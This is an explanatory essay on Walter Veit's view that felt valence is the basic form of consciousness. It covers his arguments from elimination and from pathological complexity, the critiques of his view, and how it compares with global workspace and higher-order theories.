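# Walter Veit's view that feeling good or bad is the basic form of consciousness

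## What does Veit claim, and why does he pick feeling over sensing, selfhood and unity?

Walter Veit is a philosopher at the University of Reading who writes about animal minds and evolution. He argues that the first conscious states to evolve were simple feelings of good and bad. He thinks that seeing colours, having a sense of self and living through a continuous stream of experience came later and built on those feelings. He calls this an evaluation-first or valence-first view and defends it in a 2023 book, *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness*.

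Valence is the positive or negative character of a state, such as the pleasantness of warmth or the badness of pain. In *On Valence*, Carruthers treats it as the good or bad aspect of all desires, emotions and moods. He contrasts the theory that valence is a command directed at an experience ("more of this!") with the theory that it represents how good or bad something is for the animal. Evaluative experience is conscious experience that has valence. Sentience here means the capacity for evaluative experience, though some authors use the word for subjective experience of any kind.

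Philosophers also distinguish two meanings of "conscious". A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, notes that the standard examples include sights, sounds, emotions and bodily sensations, and often thoughts. Information is access conscious when it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Veit's thesis is about phenomenal consciousness. He wants to know when it first felt like something to be an animal, and what it felt like.

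George John Romanes, a follower of Darwin, wrote in 1883 that he could hardly imagine a consciousness so dim that it did not prefer some of its states to others, and he thought this needed little further justification. A century later the neuroscientist Michel Cabanac, whom Veit credits as an inspiration, proposed that pleasure was both the origin of consciousness and a single scale for making decisions. Veit agrees with Romanes's conclusion but thinks a modern theory needs more support than one man's intuition, so he offers an argument.

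### What "first" means

The claim that feeling came first could mean that valenced experience evolved earliest, that it is the core of consciousness, or that it is the best place to start explaining everything else. One of these could be true without the others. Veit asserts all three, some more clearly than others.

In *The role of consciousness in adaptive behaviour*, a summary of his book, Veit (2025) calls evaluative experience the best candidate for the origin of consciousness. He dates that origin to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal body forms around 540 million years ago. He thinks sensory experience and self-awareness probably followed fairly quickly, and that the unified field and flow found in human experience came later and vary a good deal between species.

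Veit also makes the explanatory claim that other kinds of experience are less puzzling once an animal has felt evaluations. In his view, sensory experience enriches this basic capacity by letting the animal tell more kinds of stimuli apart, and self-awareness lets it distinguish stimuli that come from inside its body from those that come from outside.

Veit treats consciousness as having several dimensions and refers openly to its non-evaluative aspects, so calling evaluation its "core" does not mean that all experience is evaluative. In 2022 he came close to saying that to have phenomenal experience just is to have evaluative experience. Taken literally, this would mean that someone who looks at a blue wall with perfect indifference either has no experience of it or in fact likes or dislikes it a little. His later reply to critics, *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*,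 makes a more modest claim. It argues that sensory experience, self-awareness and even dreams can benefit an animal only by affecting what it does, and that they do this through evaluation. This explains how the other kinds of experience are useful but leaves open what they are like, so an experience of blue need not feel good or bad.

### The elimination argument

Veit's main argument for the evolutionary claim proceeds by elimination. He takes his list of candidates from Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, who wanted to replace the question "how conscious is this animal?" with a profile for each species. They distinguish five dimensions:

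- perceptual richness, or how finely an animal's senses discriminate in experience;
- evaluative richness, or the variety of its positive and negative feelings;
- unity at a time, the binding of what it experiences at one moment into a single perspective;
- unity across time, the linking of experiences through memory and anticipation;
- selfhood, the awareness of itself as distinct from the world.

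Veit asks which of these could have been there at the very beginning, and strikes out four.

An argument like this is only as good as its list. Birch and colleagues drew theirs up to compare living species, which is a different job from listing possible ancestors of all experience, and Veit himself allows that researchers may discover more dimensions. He also has to rule out the possibility that two or more of the five arrived together. His reason is that a package deal would leave a very wide explanatory gap, meaning the gap between a physical description of a nervous system and an account of why any of it feels like something. A smaller problem is certainly a nicer one to have. But the wish for a smaller problem is a reason to investigate a hypothesis, and falls short of evidence that evolution took the smaller step. (Veit does have a better reason in the background, which is that complex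 traits usually evolve piecemeal.)

Veit first rules out **unity across time** as the basic form of consciousness. Researchers still dispute whether mammals and birds have episodic memory, the ability to recall particular past events, but most readily accept that these animals are conscious. So consciousness does not seem to need a remembered past or an imagined future. Veit suggests that the earliest experience may have been intermittent and only later become a continuous stream.

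This is his most persuasive step, at least for long stretches of time. He admits that very short ones are harder. People who see a quick series of still pictures experience motion, which is some evidence that human experience flows by its nature. Veit's first sentient animal also keeps doing what feels good and changes course when it starts to feel bad, so a feeling has to last long enough to affect its next movement. Veit could reply that a feeling can last without the animal experiencing it *as* lasting. That seems right, but his account would then leave out only the experience of time and would still need feelings to have some duration.

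**Unity at a time** is harder to set aside, since many theorists regard a single point of view as part of what consciousness is. Veit points to animals whose brain halves work more independently than human ones do. Birch and colleagues had suggested birds, which lack the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the mammalian cortex. Veit prefers fish and reptiles, because birds have more connections lower in the brain and more pathways that carry information to the same side. If such animals have experiences that are less unified than a human's, then unity comes in degrees and could have increased over evolution. He adds that a mind that feels only "good" and "bad" has very little to unify.

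Partial disunity in a trout is still far from an experience with no unity at all, since each half of the trout's brain may integrate plenty of information on its own. Veit's own account of valence raises another difficulty. He thinks felt valence was useful because it put an animal's competing needs on one scale, which is a way of integrating them. He partly anticipates this problem by distinguishing the trivial unity of being one living body from the unity that animals achieve as their experience grows more complex. But it isn't clear whether the first valence needed only the trivial kind.

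Daichi Suzuki, a critic of Veit who works on the evolution of vertebrate brains, observes that the main evaluative structures in vertebrates lie below the cortex and connect across both sides of the brain, even in patients whose surgeons have cut the link between the hemispheres. Veit reasonably welcomes this as a sign that evaluation is ancient, because the brain regions involved are old. But Suzuki took it to suggest that an integrated evaluative system and a single conscious subject may go together, and the anatomy fits that reading just as well.

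Veit also rejects **selfhood** as the basic form of consciousness. He considers a minimal kind, less demanding than recognising oneself in a mirror, which any moving animal needs to tell changes caused by its own movement from changes in the world. He objects that an organism can do this without feeling anything. Bacteria keep track of internal and external states, and he does not think they are conscious. An *experience* of self requires more, and he thinks it consists of sorting experiences that already exist into inner and outer.

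He also rejects the view, which he associates with the philosopher Evan Thompson, that all living things have a primitive self-awareness because they produce and maintain their own boundaries. Veit objects that if being alive is enough to be conscious, natural selection has nothing to act on, so the view cannot explain why some creatures should have more or richer experience than others.

This step in Veit's argument is weakest where it relies on bacteria. He grants that even bacteria show perception, evaluation and a capacity to distinguish self from other. If their unfelt self-recognition counts against selfhood as the origin of experience, their unfelt evaluation ought to count against valence, his own candidate. He needs some reason to think that evaluation, unlike the other two capacities, turned into feeling at some point and did so first.

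**Sensory experience** is the last rival, and Veit's argument against it is supposed to supply that reason. On the usual view, being conscious means having the world or one's own body represented in a certain way. Veit objects that this leaves out the subject for whom anything matters, and that it raises the familiar question of why the same information could not be processed without experience. He thinks evaluation is different because it already involves both organism and environment and bears directly on what to do next. Whether food is good, for example, depends on the food and on whether the animal is hungry. He even says that the felt aspect of an evaluation constitutes its function, which is to matter to the organism.

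Even if all of that is right, it shows only that theories modelled on vision leave something important out. It doesn't show that sensory experience evolved later, which the elimination argument requires. The question of whether processing could happen without experience also applies to evaluation. Pober, in *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, argues that unconscious processes can do the evaluating. Veit concedes that the gap is narrower here but not closed, and that separating conscious from non-conscious evaluation remains hard. The argument therefore relies mostly on a step that depends on a judgment that an unfelt evaluation is harder to make sense of than an unfelt perception. Some readers will share that judgment, but the step gives others little reason to accept it.

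In *Hedonic valence at the core of consciousness*, a review of the book, Meertens (2024) raises the separate worry that even if the elimination succeeded, knowing how a nervous system produces pain might not explain how it produces a unified field of experience. Researchers might then have five problems to explain instead of one. Meertens thinks this could be an advantage, since they could take the problems one by one, but it is not the advantage Veit claims.

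### What people say about a robot

Veit also draws support from surveys. Philosophers often say it is obvious that seeing red and feeling pain both feel like something. Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, tested whether people without philosophical training agree.

In their best-known experiment, which Wyrwa describes, participants read about either a human or a simple robot that did not look human. The agent had to find a red box among boxes of several colours and put it in front of a door. In one version the agent did this, and participants were asked whether it saw red. In the other version the box gave the agent an electric shock, the agent did not try to move the box again, and participants were asked whether the agent felt pain. They answered on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), with 4 for "not sure". Philosophers ascribed both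 states to the human and neither to the robot. Laypeople were willing to say that the robot saw red, but they denied that it felt pain.

Laypeople resisted the idea that the robot could smell familiar pleasant or unpleasant things, but were more willing to say it could smell isoamyl acetate, a chemical whose name means nothing to most people. Sytsma and Machery proposed that ordinary people connect subjective experience with valence, or how good or bad something feels. Veit understandably liked this proposal, because if people without philosophical training already think of experience this way, philosophers' fixation on colour starts to look like a professional habit.

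The basic pattern has held up fairly well. Wyrwa reports that the study was among 40 chosen for a large replication project, which again found that laypeople were more likely than philosophers to say the robot saw red. In 2019 Sytsma and Eyuphan Ozdemir asked whether the robot was "experiencing" red or pain, and got similar answers.

People's answers depend somewhat on the wording of the question, though. "Saw red" might just mean "detected red", which a camera can do. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma discusses an experiment by Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols that gave participants a checklist with "detected", "located" and "identified" on it alongside "saw". Only 7 of 25 people ticked that the robot saw green, against 16 of 28 for a human. Sytsma was reasonably suspicious of the human figures, since only half of those participants said that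 a normal student who had correctly picked out a green box had *detected* green. When he repeated the test with 90 people and a blue box, 42% said that the robot saw blue, against 67.5% for the human. With another 100 people and the wording "saw the blue box", the figure for the robot rose to slightly over half. Sytsma returned to the worry about "seeing" in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (2018).

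None of this hurts Veit very much, because he needs the valence explanation more than the finding about red. But the valence explanation has fared worst. Sytsma (2013), in *Revisiting the Valence Account*, presented new evidence against it and proposed instead that ordinary people tend to think of colours and pains as qualities of objects and bodies, present whether or not anyone is aware of them. So when Veit cited the robot studies in 2022 to support an evaluation-first view, Sytsma, who had co-written them, had already abandoned the interpretation that made them useful to Veit.

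Others doubt that the method can reveal a folk concept of consciousness at all. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, found limits to using artificial subjects like robots, and concluded that laypeople do have an idea of felt qualities, but a more physical one than philosophers have. Wyrwa thinks that study taught its participants new categories and then measured how they used them. Wyrwa also objects that a couple of mental states are too small a sample. To learn whether people group experiences by how they feel, researchers would have to test the whole range of experiences, from sounds to mental images, along with mental states that have no feel.

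Veit uses the surveys partly to answer the argument that the redness of red must be the heart of the problem because everyone finds it obvious. This use is sound, since the argument depends on whether everyone does. But even if the results had fully supported Veit, they would be almost no evidence that valence *evolved* first. How modern people sort mental states, or which ones they will attribute to a robot, doesn't show what animals felt in the Cambrian. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose work Veit draws on heavily, makes a similar point when he accepts that the studies may be right about everyday thinking but adds that everyday thinking may be wrong.

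### What is there to evaluate?

Suzuki's more basic objection is that an evaluation is an evaluation *of* something, so he doubts that any creature could have evaluative experience and nothing else. He agrees that consciousness research has neglected feeling, and says that an animal with senses but no feelings would be a reflex robot. But if an animal had feelings and didn't experience a world, he says, it would be living in a "hedonic dream" and unable to act sensibly in the real world.

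Veit replies that the thing evaluated does not have to be conscious. Nervous systems processed sensory information long before there was any conscious experience. In a Cambrian animal crawling towards food, for example, the nervous system would register chemicals in the water and control the crawling unconsciously. The animal's only conscious experience would be a feeling that amounts to "carry on" or "stop". Conscious sensation would help such an animal make better decisions, and Veit expects that it evolved soon afterwards, but the feeling could guide the animal's behaviour without it.

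This reply answers the charge of incoherence. People sometimes feel uneasy without knowing why, and the unease can still make them leave the room. But they can also see the room, so the example doesn't show that unease could be the whole of a mind. The reply also creates a difficulty, because the more competently Veit's animal handles the world without conscious sensation, the less clear it is why its evaluations couldn't be unconscious too.

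Veit's case would be much stronger if there were a living animal with feelings but no sensory experience. In his book, he proposes gastropods, the group that includes snails and slugs, as a candidate. The sea slug *Aplysia* learns, and gastropods respond to harmful stimuli in ways rich enough to suggest that something might feel bad to them. Suzuki objects that giving *Aplysia* a score for evaluation doesn't show that it feels anything. By the same method, one could score the single-celled *Paramecium* for perception, and Veit does not believe that *Paramecium* is conscious.

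Veit largely concedes the point. He says he uses the five dimensions only to describe animals that are already conscious, so an unconscious creature can't be placed on them, however clever its evaluations are. He also accepts that gastropods may be unconscious. Before confidently ascribing experience to them, he would want evidence that they trade off competing motivations on a common scale, and that their way of life poses complex enough trade-offs to make felt evaluation worth having. His answer leaves the evaluation-first view without a confirmed example of the kind of mind that is supposed to have come first.

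Insects present the reverse problem, since Godfrey-Smith has discussed the possibility that some of them register the world without evaluating it. Veit points to evidence that insects have evaluative experience, but he also allows, as Meertens reports, that some animals may have lost the evaluative layer once it stopped being useful. If an animal can lose its feelings of good and bad and remain conscious, then Meertens is right that valence is not a necessary condition for consciousness, and "core" can no longer mean something every conscious creature has. Allowing for such losses also makes the historical claim harder to test. The claim would fit a species with feelings and no sensory experience, as a survivor of the original condition, and also a species with sensory experience and no feelings, as one that had lost them. Neither discovery could settle which came first without a family tree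 showing the order of events.

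## Why would evolution produce felt good and bad, when unfelt evaluation might do?

Veit accepts that bacteria can evaluate things without feeling anything. So even if feelings of good and bad came before every other kind of experience, he still has to explain what feeling added. His explanation is the pathological complexity thesis, which he put forward in *Complexity and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2022): "The function of consciousness is to enable the agent to respond to pathological complexity."

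Every organism has limited time and energy to divide between growing, feeding, staying safe and reproducing, and biologists call its way of dividing them a life-history strategy. Pathological complexity is a measure of how hard it is to find the best strategy. Veit proposes to calculate it by counting the parameters and constraints in the mathematical models biologists use for such problems. A longer life, more life stages, a changeable environment, more predators or a body that can do more things can all raise it. The term has nothing to do with germs or suffering, and Veit admits that "life history complexity" might have been a less confusing name.

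Veit modelled the thesis on an older one by Godfrey-Smith, who proposed in 1996 that the function of cognition is to deal with complexity in the environment. Veit thinks this leaves out half the problem. An animal with many moving parts also has to work out what to do with them, and even perfect knowledge of its surroundings wouldn't be enough for that.

### More ways to move, more to decide

Veit's historical argument starts with nerves and muscles, which allowed a large collection of cells to move as one animal. Moving the whole body one way rules out moving it another way, so these animals faced choices that a sponge does not. As their possible actions multiplied, so did the trade-offs between them, until there were far too many to settle one by one.

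Simple arithmetic (not Veit's) shows how fast the number of possible action sequences grows. An animal that can make four movements at each of ten successive moments has 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or about a million. With eight possible movements, it has 8¹⁰, or about a billion. Behavioural ecologists run into the same difficulty when they model animals, and they usually limit the model to a few options.

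Veit suggests that animals evolved feelings that roughly track what is good for their survival and reproduction. The animal then only has to do whatever feels best, or least bad. He calls such animals "Benthamite creatures", after Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher who thought that pleasure and pain govern human conduct.

Veit also uses the thesis to explain a puzzle in the fossil record. A burst of new body forms appeared about 575 million years ago, well before the Cambrian, and later in this period some animals crawled over the seafloor. Most of the larger, mobile ones then disappeared. Veit argues that their bodies could do more and more but they had no efficient way of choosing what to do, and that Cambrian animals succeeded because they had one.

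Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg, who have their own theory of how consciousness evolved, objected that the earlier animals lasted for 33 million years, a long time to survive if they couldn't manage their bodies. Veit replied in 2023 that he had meant the missing evaluative system to be one of several causes of their extinction. These animals grazed on mats of microbes, and as the mats dwindled, they couldn't evolve the more complex designs that might have saved them.

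This could be true, but little supports it. Fossils can show that an animal crawled, but not how it weighed one action against another. Veit infers from the earlier animals' extinction that they lacked a good way of choosing between actions, but their extinction is what he wants to explain. Even if they did lack one, an efficient way of choosing without feelings might also have saved them.

### One scale for hunger and danger

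Veit's efficient system is a common currency, a single scale on which an animal can compare different needs, dangers and opportunities. Biologists use fitness, or success at surviving and reproducing, as a common currency in their models. But no animal can calculate how many descendants each action will bring, so it needs a simpler stand-in for fitness. Veit, following Cabanac, thinks pleasure and displeasure are that stand-in.

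In this invented example, again not Veit's, an animal can hide or forage. Hiding protects it from predators but may leave it to starve, while foraging makes starvation less likely but exposes it to predators. If the two risks are independent, its chance of survival is the chance of not starving multiplied by the chance of escaping predators.

| Condition | Action | Risk of starving | Risk from predators | Chance of survival |
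|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hide | 30% | 1% | 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.693 |
| Hungry | Forage | 5% | 10% | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 |
| Well fed | Hide | 2% | 1% | 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.970 |
| Well fed | Forage | 0% | 10% | 1.00 × 0.90 = 0.900 |

A hungry animal should forage and a well-fed one should hide, even if predators are equally dangerous to both. An animal with separate rules for hunger and danger would have no way to decide between them. If it weighs both risks on one scale, it can respond to the greater one.

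The scale also shows how much danger a meal is worth. The hungry animal does better by foraging until the risk from predators reaches about 27%, but the well-fed one should stay home once the risk passes about 3%. Veit argues that animals need to know how much better one option is than another when they trade off, say, sleeping against drinking, and a bare ranking of options leaves this out.

So there is a good case for a single, graded scale, but nothing in the table has to be *felt*. A spreadsheet could do these sums, and so could a network of neurons that felt nothing. Veit himself notes that Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, whose work on choice he cites in support of a common currency, do not argue that this currency must be conscious.

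### Liking without feeling

Pober grants that Cambrian animals needed a common currency, but he objects that at least two unfelt systems could have supplied it, and that both probably evolved before felt pleasure and pain did.

One of them is unconscious affect, which he thinks does the same job as a conscious feeling without the experience. His main evidence comes from experiments that Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger published in 2005. They showed people happy or angry faces too briefly to notice, and people reported no significant change in how they felt. But when thirsty people then poured themselves a fruit drink, they poured more than a comparison group after happy faces and less after angry ones. In another version, people took a sip and rated the drink as tastier and worth more money after happy faces than after angry ones, and again reported no change in how they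 felt.

Berridge and Winkielman thought the faces produced an emotional reaction, not just a belief such as "this drink is good", because hidden faces also affect the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, and change how well the skin conducts electricity, a standard sign of arousal.

Pober compares this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain respond to things they say they can't see. He also argues that if felt and unfelt affect serve the same function, and the felt kind is more complex and uses more resources, natural selection should favour the unfelt kind. Cambrian animals with only unfelt affect would then have outcompeted any that happened to have feelings.

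The experiments are good evidence that evaluations can change what people do without changing the feelings they report. They're weaker evidence that people felt nothing, because a very faint feeling might not show up in mood ratings. Everyone in these studies was also already capable of conscious feelings, so the effect of a hidden face on their behavior doesn't show that an animal could manage with unfelt evaluations alone.

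The argument about resources also depends on Pober's assumption that feeling uses more of them than unfelt evaluation does. Veit thinks a crude overall feeling is simpler than an internal ranking of options and would have evolved more easily. Neither offers a measurement, and it's hard to see how anyone could make one without already knowing which mechanisms produce feelings.

### Learning what is good

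Pober puts more weight on the reward system, the brain machinery that learns which things are worth pursuing. It compares the reward an animal expected with the reward it got, and adjusts its expectation by part of the difference:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

Suppose an animal expects a patch of food to be worth 4, finds it is worth 10, and has a learning rate of 0.5. It will now value the patch at 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7. If it finds nothing there the next day, the value drops to 3.5. These values are also a common currency, since the animal can use them to compare food, warmth and safety.

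People are not conscious of these calculations, and sometimes they aren't conscious of the reward either. Pober cites a study by Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues in which people worked for sums of money that were flashed too briefly for them to see. Larger sums still produced more activity in a brain area linked to motivation and a stronger skin response.

Pober argues that an unfelt record of values had to come before feeling, because feelings can't be stored. An animal that felt bad yesterday, ate something and felt better gains nothing from this today unless it kept a record of what worked. Without one, it "might just flop around" the next time it felt bad.

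He is right that learning requires a record. But Veit's first sentient animal, which carries on or changes course depending on how things feel, wouldn't have to learn anything. It could be born with that tendency and would need only a moment's memory. Bacteria follow chemical trails in much this way, though, so this answer explains how momentary evaluation could be useful but not why it should be felt.

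The dates are less clear than Pober's argument requires. He says the reward system goes back at least to the common ancestor of all mammals, which lived long after the Cambrian. Veit offers better evidence for an early date. He notes that dopamine, a chemical central to reward, seems to be at least as old as the body plan with matching left and right sides. Even nematodes, tiny worms that many people assume feel nothing, use it to organise their movements. Veit takes this as a sign that valence is ancient, but we would also expect it if the machinery of evaluation existed long before anything felt good or bad.

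Someone might still object that a reward is only a reward because it is pleasant, so pleasure had to come first. Pober agrees that something has to make a system a reward system rather than, for example, one for recognising objects. But he thinks unfelt liking can do this, and he cites the research on unconscious affect to show that it does.

### What Veit concedes

Other critics have made similar points. In *Pathological Complexity and the Function of Consciousness in Nature* (2025), Veit describes a weaker thesis by the philosopher Christian de Weerd, that coping with high pathological complexity requires evaluation, conscious or not. Veit also groups Pober's objection with one by Fischer and Barrett in *On the Utility of the Pathological Complexity Thesis* (2025). In December 2025, he said he would answer both in the journal *Philosophia*, where his paper *Valence, mirror self-recognition,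 and the gradualist evolution of consciousness* (2026) is in press.

The philosopher David Spurrett had already raised a version of this problem for Veit in 2023. He pointed out that an unfelt ranking of actions could solve the problem of choice, and that most of the processing in Veit's account is unconscious anyway. This processing reduces all the information about the animal's needs and surroundings to what Spurrett called a "simple hedonic 'executive summary'", which raises the question of why the summary couldn't be unconscious too.

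In reply, Veit accepted that evolution might have found a solution other than sentience. He claimed only that feeling was efficient, probably easier to evolve than an internal ranking, and perhaps the best solution in the circumstances. He added that engineers had struggled to build robots that could handle the choices even simple animals face. That may show how hard the problem is, but it doesn't show that feeling is the solution, and the argument will look weaker as robots improve.

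Veit can concede that unfelt evaluation was possible and still claim that feeling is what evolved. A trait can have a function even if something else could have done the same job. Legs, for example, are for moving around, even though snakes move without them.

Veit's evidence that feeling evolved is weaker if an unfelt common currency would have worked too. He says that a common currency would imply sentience, or at least strongly indicate it, and he treats bumblebees' ability to weigh rewards against drawbacks as strong evidence that insects are sentient. But if the currency could be unfelt, the bees' behaviour shows that they can compare unlike things and leaves open whether they feel anything. The test he proposes has the same limitation. He says it would count against his theory if animals with very complex lives couldn't make such trade-offs while animals with simpler lives could. That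 would test whether complexity goes with a common currency, but not whether the currency is felt.

Feeling may also have had disadvantages. In *Comparative Consciousness Research in Ecological Context*, Veit (2025) says that consciousness makes an animal's life simpler in some ways and more complex in others, because it creates a new domain in which things can go wrong. For example, an animal can come to enjoy what harms it. This makes it more important to say what the benefit of feeling was. Pober thinks Veit could still do this, perhaps by developing his ideas about feeling and agency, but Veit would have to identify the advantage of a *conscious* currency over an unconscious one.

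### Is the feeling the control process?

Veit sometimes writes as if the feeling itself drives behaviour. In his book he mentions a "commanding sensation", and says that things have to feel a certain way to work. In *Closing the Cartesian Bureau de Change*, Frankish (2026) objects to this way of talking, though he agrees that evaluation is the core of consciousness. Frankish is an illusionist, which means he thinks that pains and pleasures are real states with real effects, but that the private inner qualities people seem to find in them ("qualia") don't exist.

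He objects that a state needs only the right effects to make an animal turn around, not an inner quality, and that natural selection can respond only to effects. If Veit thinks that a private quality of badness moves the animal, he still has to explain why physical processes come with any experience at all (the hard problem of consciousness), and starting with something as simple as "good" or "bad" doesn't make that easier.

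The title of Frankish's paper plays on the "Cartesian theatre", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's mocking name for a place in the mind where an inner observer watches experience. Frankish thinks that a tiny bureau de change (a currency exchange), where the observer receives only good and bad feelings, is as mysterious as the whole theatre. If he's right, Veit doesn't narrow the explanatory gap just by choosing a simpler experience.

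In his December 2025 reply, Veit writes that feelings and the control process "are identical", and denies that feelings have any causal power beyond that process. To feel bad is to be in a state that combines information from the body and the surroundings and uses it to steer the whole animal, and the feeling is what that state is like "from the inside". He doesn't settle whether the identity depends only on what the state does or partly on the biological material that does it, and he calls his position a hybrid of the two views.

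This answers Frankish's charge, since it leaves no extra quality for an inner observer to receive. People who take the hard problem seriously will still ask why being in such a state feels like anything at all. Veit expects that question to fade as the science improves, as the question of what vital spark separates living from dead matter did. He also says that his thesis doesn't depend on physicalism, because it is compatible with dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct. That claim is too broad, because on some versions of dualism experience has no physical effects and so couldn't have evolved to do anything.

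The reply answers only half of Pober's objection. If feeling bad is a certain control process, we don't need to find a separate benefit for the feeling, any more than a physicist has to explain what heat adds to the motion of molecules. Pober's argument about resources would also fail, because an animal with the right control process would need no extra resources to have the feeling.

But Pober also claims that affect can do the same job in people with and without experience. If that is true, feeling can't be identical with doing that job. Veit has to say instead that felt and unfelt liking do different things. He describes valence as shared across many control systems, so perhaps a hidden face changes how much someone drinks without producing the coordinated state of the whole animal that he identifies with feeling. Researchers could then look for things that unfelt liking can't do. But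 Veit would also have to show that Cambrian animals needed this wider coordination and couldn't have managed with something simpler and unfelt.

In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Ginsburg and Jablonka propose that a more demanding process, unlimited associative learning, marks the arrival of consciousness. This open-ended learning lets an animal keep acquiring new and complex behaviour. They think it ties together several features of consciousness, including evaluation, attention, memory over time and a distinction between self and other. Veit agrees that consciousness arose in the Cambrian and that evaluation is necessary for it, but he thinks a complex evaluative system was enough. He suspects that their list describes minds already on the way to being human, and he points out that they allow for sentient animals without this kind of learning. They ask him why comb jellies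 and jellyfish, which have evaluative systems, shouldn't count as sentient. As with gastropods, he would first want to know whether these animals have a common currency. Ginsburg and Jablonka's account has the advantage of including the memory that Pober says useful evaluation needs. But it doesn't explain why any of this should be felt, since open-ended learning might also happen unconsciously.

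## How does the view differ from global workspace and higher-order theories?

Veit still needs a way to distinguish evaluations that are felt from those that are not. Global workspace theory and higher-order theories start from a more general version of this problem, which is to explain what changes when information the brain was already processing becomes conscious. Each gives the same explanation for feeling pain as for seeing a patch of blue.

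The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who helped develop global workspace theory, defended it in a 2022 public debate, which Mudrik, Boly and colleagues wrote up in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*. In his account, many specialised brain systems work unconsciously at the same time, and they are linked by the workspace, a network of neurons with long connections spread widely over the cortex. The workspace can hold only one item at a time, so items compete to get in, and a strong signal and attention both help an item do so. The item that gets in sets off an "ignition", a sudden burst of activity that lasts at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, and the workspace broadcasts the item to the systems for memory, speech and deliberate action. For Dehaene, being conscious of something is having it available to these systems through the workspace.

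Higher-order theories start from the idea that a state isn't conscious if you are wholly unaware of being in it. A first-order state represents something in the world or the body, such as a red apple. It becomes conscious when the mind also represents itself as being in that state. The philosopher David Rosenthal, who defends this approach in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*, takes the second representation to be a thought, usually an unconscious one. Stephen Fleming, who spoke for higher-order theories in the debate, prefers a simpler, automatic process that tracks how reliable the first-order signal is.

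### One burn, three accounts

If a cook touches a hot pan, the hand jerks back by reflex before the cook feels anything. None of the theories compared here uses consciousness to explain that movement.

On the workspace account, the brain then registers heat, place and damage unconsciously. The pain becomes conscious when this information outcompetes other information, perhaps about a conversation or a boiling pot, and ignites the workspace. The cook can now say where it hurts, remember it and go to find cold water. The badness of the pain plays no special part in making it conscious. The badness also has to enter the workspace to become conscious, and Dehaene says the same about sadness.

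On Rosenthal's account, the cook could be in pain, and wince because of it, without the pain being conscious. It becomes conscious when the cook has a thought like "I am in pain". The cook doesn't have to put this thought into words or notice having it.

On Veit's view, the pain of a burn from a hot pan is conscious when the badness of the burn goes onto a common scale, where it is weighed against such things as the wish not to drop the pan, and helps to steer the whole animal. The pain doesn't have to be broadcast to a system for report, as in global workspace theories, or be the object of a thought, as in higher-order theories.

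The theories can disagree about a cook who is burned while carrying hot oil through a crowded kitchen and notices only after putting the oil down. Dehaene would say that the pain wasn't conscious at first because it hadn't entered the global workspace. Rosenthal could say that the cook had an unconscious pain before noticing it. Veit's view gives a less definite answer. If the burn made the cook hurry, its badness was already affecting the cook's behavior as a whole, which suggests that the cook felt it, whatever the cook says later. If it changed only the grip of one hand, perhaps the cook didn't feel it. To settle such cases, Veit would have to say how much coordination is enough.

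The theory that most directly opposes Veit's view is a higher-order theory of emotion that the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown published in 2017. They argue that fear arises when general-purpose networks in the cortex, which also make people conscious of sights and sounds, represent the person as being in danger. In their view, the circuits below the cortex that detect threats and make an animal freeze or its heart race work unconsciously and do not themselves produce fear.

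LeDoux and Brown think emotion requires some representation of a self. Veit thinks feeling comes first and a sense of self is built on it. LeDoux and Brown's account fits fear better than pain. Being afraid of a hot stove plausibly involves some idea of danger to oneself, but it is much less obvious that the pain of a burn must. Veit could accept much of what they say about human fear and deny that it applies to the first simple feelings.

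| | Global workspace | Higher-order | Evaluation-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a state conscious | Ignition and broadcast | A representation or monitoring of the state | In the first animals to feel, being a valenced state that steers the whole animal |
| Place of valence | One kind of content among many | One kind among many; for LeDoux and Brown, emotion also needs a self | The first and most basic kind of experience |
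| Weight given to report | One sign of broadcast | For Rosenthal, the best evidence in humans | Useful in humans, less so for distant species |
| Which animals qualify | Dehaene includes monkeys and crows | Rosenthal includes many animals' sensations; Fleming leaves the question open | Animals with complex lives and a common currency |

Veit draws only some of these contrasts himself. In his doctoral thesis, *Health, Agency, and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Veit (2022) presents his view as a way out of a "false dilemma" between theories that model all experience on sensing the world and theories that model it on self-awareness. Elsewhere, he puts Dehaene's theory in the sensory group. He also rejects attempts to explain consciousness by any single function, and gives the global workspace as an example. The different conclusions about the distracted cook follow from his view, but he doesn't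 discuss such a case.

Veit's two categories fit these rival theories rather loosely. Dehaene's workspace can hold memories and the knowledge of having made a mistake, as well as sights and sounds, and Fleming's monitoring process hardly counts as a self.

### Vision and verbal report

Veit also criticises how these theories developed. Behaviourists had made the study of inner experience disreputable, so when scientists returned to it, they began with human vision, which they could control in a laboratory. He thinks their theories then treated all other experience as a kind of seeing. One of his examples is the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who concluded that all consciousness is perceptual while granting that almost all the evidence he had reviewed came from vision science.

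This is largely right as a description of the experiments. One of Dehaene's main pieces of evidence comes from monkeys that had to report whether they saw a faint dot. Visual areas responded strongly to the dot whether or not the monkeys reported it, but neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, ignited only when the monkeys reported a dot, even one that wasn't there. Dehaene himself urged his colleagues to study more than vision. But there are exceptions, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth's proposal, which Mudrik and colleagues include, that emotional experience comes from the brain's predictions about the state of the body. His proposal gives valence a large role.

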